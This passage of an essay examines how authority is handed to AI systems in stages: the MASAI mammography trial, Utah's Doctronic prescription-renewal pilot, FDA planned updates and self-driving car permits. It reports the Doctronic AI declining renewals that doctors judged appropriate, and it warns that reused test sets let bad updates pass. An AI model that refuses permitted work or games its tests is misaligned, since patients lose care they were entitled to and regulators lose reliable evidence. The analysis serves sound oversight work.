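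The FDA could accept those errors partly because the authorisation was narrow. It covered adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software could not start any treatment. An unnecessary referral means an extra visit to a specialist. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually develops slowly and the next test is only a year away. Many patients with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, so for them the alternative to the software was no test. The company accepted responsibility for the software's errors and took out malpractice insurance, so the clinic's doctors did not have to answer for diagnoses they had not made.

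### Letting AI decide how many radiologists look

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system decided when one was enough. The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and generally only those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every woman's images before she received her result.

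Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to the usual two readers. An early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could be due to chance but was enough to show that detection had not fallen, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the full trial the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a statistically significant difference, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

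The main test was whether the AI method missed more cancers, measured by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI method would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so it passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

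Screening also caught a larger share of all cancers with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). This gain is less impressive than it looks, because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the other extra cancers would have appeared later, and finding them early may save lives. Some might never have caused harm, but they still count towards the 80.5%. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each.

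The trial is still much better evidence than most systems have when they gain authority. It measured harm to patients and randomly assigned women to the AI method or normal practice. Much of the benefit comes from the AI deciding where a second radiologist is needed, which avoids a problem from the experiment in which radiologists gained little from AI predictions. Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method.

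A further step would be to let AI read some mammograms alone. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. But two radiologists also read every mammogram in that trial, so nobody's care depended on the AI alone. A shadow test like this is a safe way to gather evidence before letting AI move to the next stage.

### Utah's prescription renewals

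Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test AI. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company Doctronic use AI for 12 months to renew prescriptions. Doctronic must report to the office every month, and either side can end the agreement at any time. Harmed patients keep their right to sue. Federal law is also an obstacle to AI prescribing, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

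The AI in Utah's experiment can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can't renew controlled substances or injections, or change a dose. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, a doctor reviews renewals soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check a random sample. The AI must pass complicated cases to a doctor in every phase.

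Published accounts disagree about how much evidence the first phase requires. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the figure as the first 250 patients, followed by a review of the next 1,000. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The difference is large, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one case per drug. Even 250 error-free renewals in one class would be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%.

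Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor looked at the cases where the first disagreed, and at least one doctor considered renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. Out of 100 requests, the AI would have approved about two that neither doctor supported and declined about nine that a doctor would have renewed.

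These figures probably overstate the AI's reliability. A second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, so this second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Doctronic's reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention another drug, the AI and the doctor could both miss a dangerous combination, and the case would count as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI should have to check patients' health records, which could catch some of these omissions.

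After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Because a doctor was checking every prescription renewal, the lack of incidents is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities.

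Doctors have objected to the pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it, and the board complained that it had learned of the project only after the launch. The state refused, saying that doctors were still approving every renewal, but later set up a working group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

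The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. By October, Utah's programme also included pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). A state can therefore expand its use of AI quickly while keeping one system at an early stage.

### When an approved system changes

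A company that had to repeat a trial for every update might stop fixing faults. A 2022 change in the law lets the FDA approve planned updates together with a medical device. The company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and how they could affect risk. It can then release those updates without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety need a new review. Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the developer planned and had assessed at the start.

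For example, a company might plan to retrain its mammogram software for a new scanner and promise to release the update only if it detects at least as many cancers as the current version on a set of test images. This works only if the test stays difficult to pass by luck. Suppose a bad update has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tries 20 bad updates on independent test sets, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If it reuses one set instead, developers can gradually fit the software to those images. The regulator should therefore count failed attempts and require new images.

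Waymo tests each software release against its own safety criteria, but its published crash figures combine all releases. It is more cautious with new vehicles and cities. When it began using a new car model in 2026, it put specialists back behind the wheel, and in four new cities it planned to carry employees before the public. Going back a stage is sensible when a change makes the old record less relevant, and it does not require repeating the whole process.

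### The regimes compared

| Stage | What the system may do alone | Evidence for admission | Who checks | What sends it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, testing with a driver | Drive while a person watches | Company's earlier tests and plans | Safety driver, DMV | Unsafe testing |
| California, driverless testing | Drive without a person on board | 50,000 miles with a driver, safety case | DMV, police | Unreasonable risk |
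| California, deployment | Carry the public | 50,000 driverless miles, safety case | DMV, CPUC, police | Unsafe performance, misrepresentation |
| IDx-DR | Refer a patient or recommend a later test | Trial with minimum scores | FDA | Safety problems, major unapproved changes |
| MASAI | Choose one or two radiologists | Earlier studies, then a randomised trial | Researchers, at least one radiologist | Too many missed cancers |
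| Utah, phase 1 | Propose a renewal | Company's plan and expert review | Doctor, before each renewal | State can change or cancel |
| Utah, phase 2 | Renew, with later review | Consistent safety in phase 1 | Doctor, afterwards | Same |
| Utah, phase 3 | Renew most eligible prescriptions | Safety in phases 1 and 2 | Doctor, on a random sample | Same |

Staging was possible in these cases because each system had a narrow job, people could measure at least some of the harm, human performance provided a baseline, and someone could take the authority back. Utah is the weakest case because it used agreement with doctors as a substitute for measuring harm, and the published results don't show how often doctors working without AI renew a prescription wrongly.

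Taking authority back from an AI system is also easier while people still have an alternative. When Cruise stopped, its passengers could take another taxi. If Sweden trained fewer radiologists because AI had reduced their workload, it could not quickly return to having two radiologists read every mammogram.

Companies and regulators chose these jobs partly because they suited a staged handover, so they are poor evidence of how well staging would work elsewhere. Self-driving cars cover millions of miles of similar driving, and it becomes clearer within a few years whether a mammogram was read correctly. A government that let AI set its pension policy might wait decades for one result and still disagree about whether it was good.

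### What a value-laden decision could supply

A hospital that let AI choose between patients for a liver could limit the AI at first to cases where two patients are medically similar. The hospital could withdraw the system at any time, though it couldn't take back a liver it had already transplanted. It could also check whether the AI treated similar patients alike, and how often an appeal panel found that the AI had used wrong facts.

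The baseline would be harder to supply because, as with the transplant committee, matching past decisions would not make a choice right. The hospital also could not measure the harm of a wrong choice until it had agreed on a rule for weighing patients' claims. It could then give the AI more authority if the AI applied that rule accurately, but people would still have to decide whether the rule was fair.

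The medical cases also involve value judgements, which people made before or outside the tests. MASAI's researchers decided that they would accept a possible 18% increase in interval cancers but not a possible 21% increase. In Utah, one of Doctronic's founders has said the company can adjust its AI to approve more renewals. Reviewing another 250 prescriptions could help show how many extra mistakes this adjustment would cause, but not how many would be worth accepting to spare other patients a delay.
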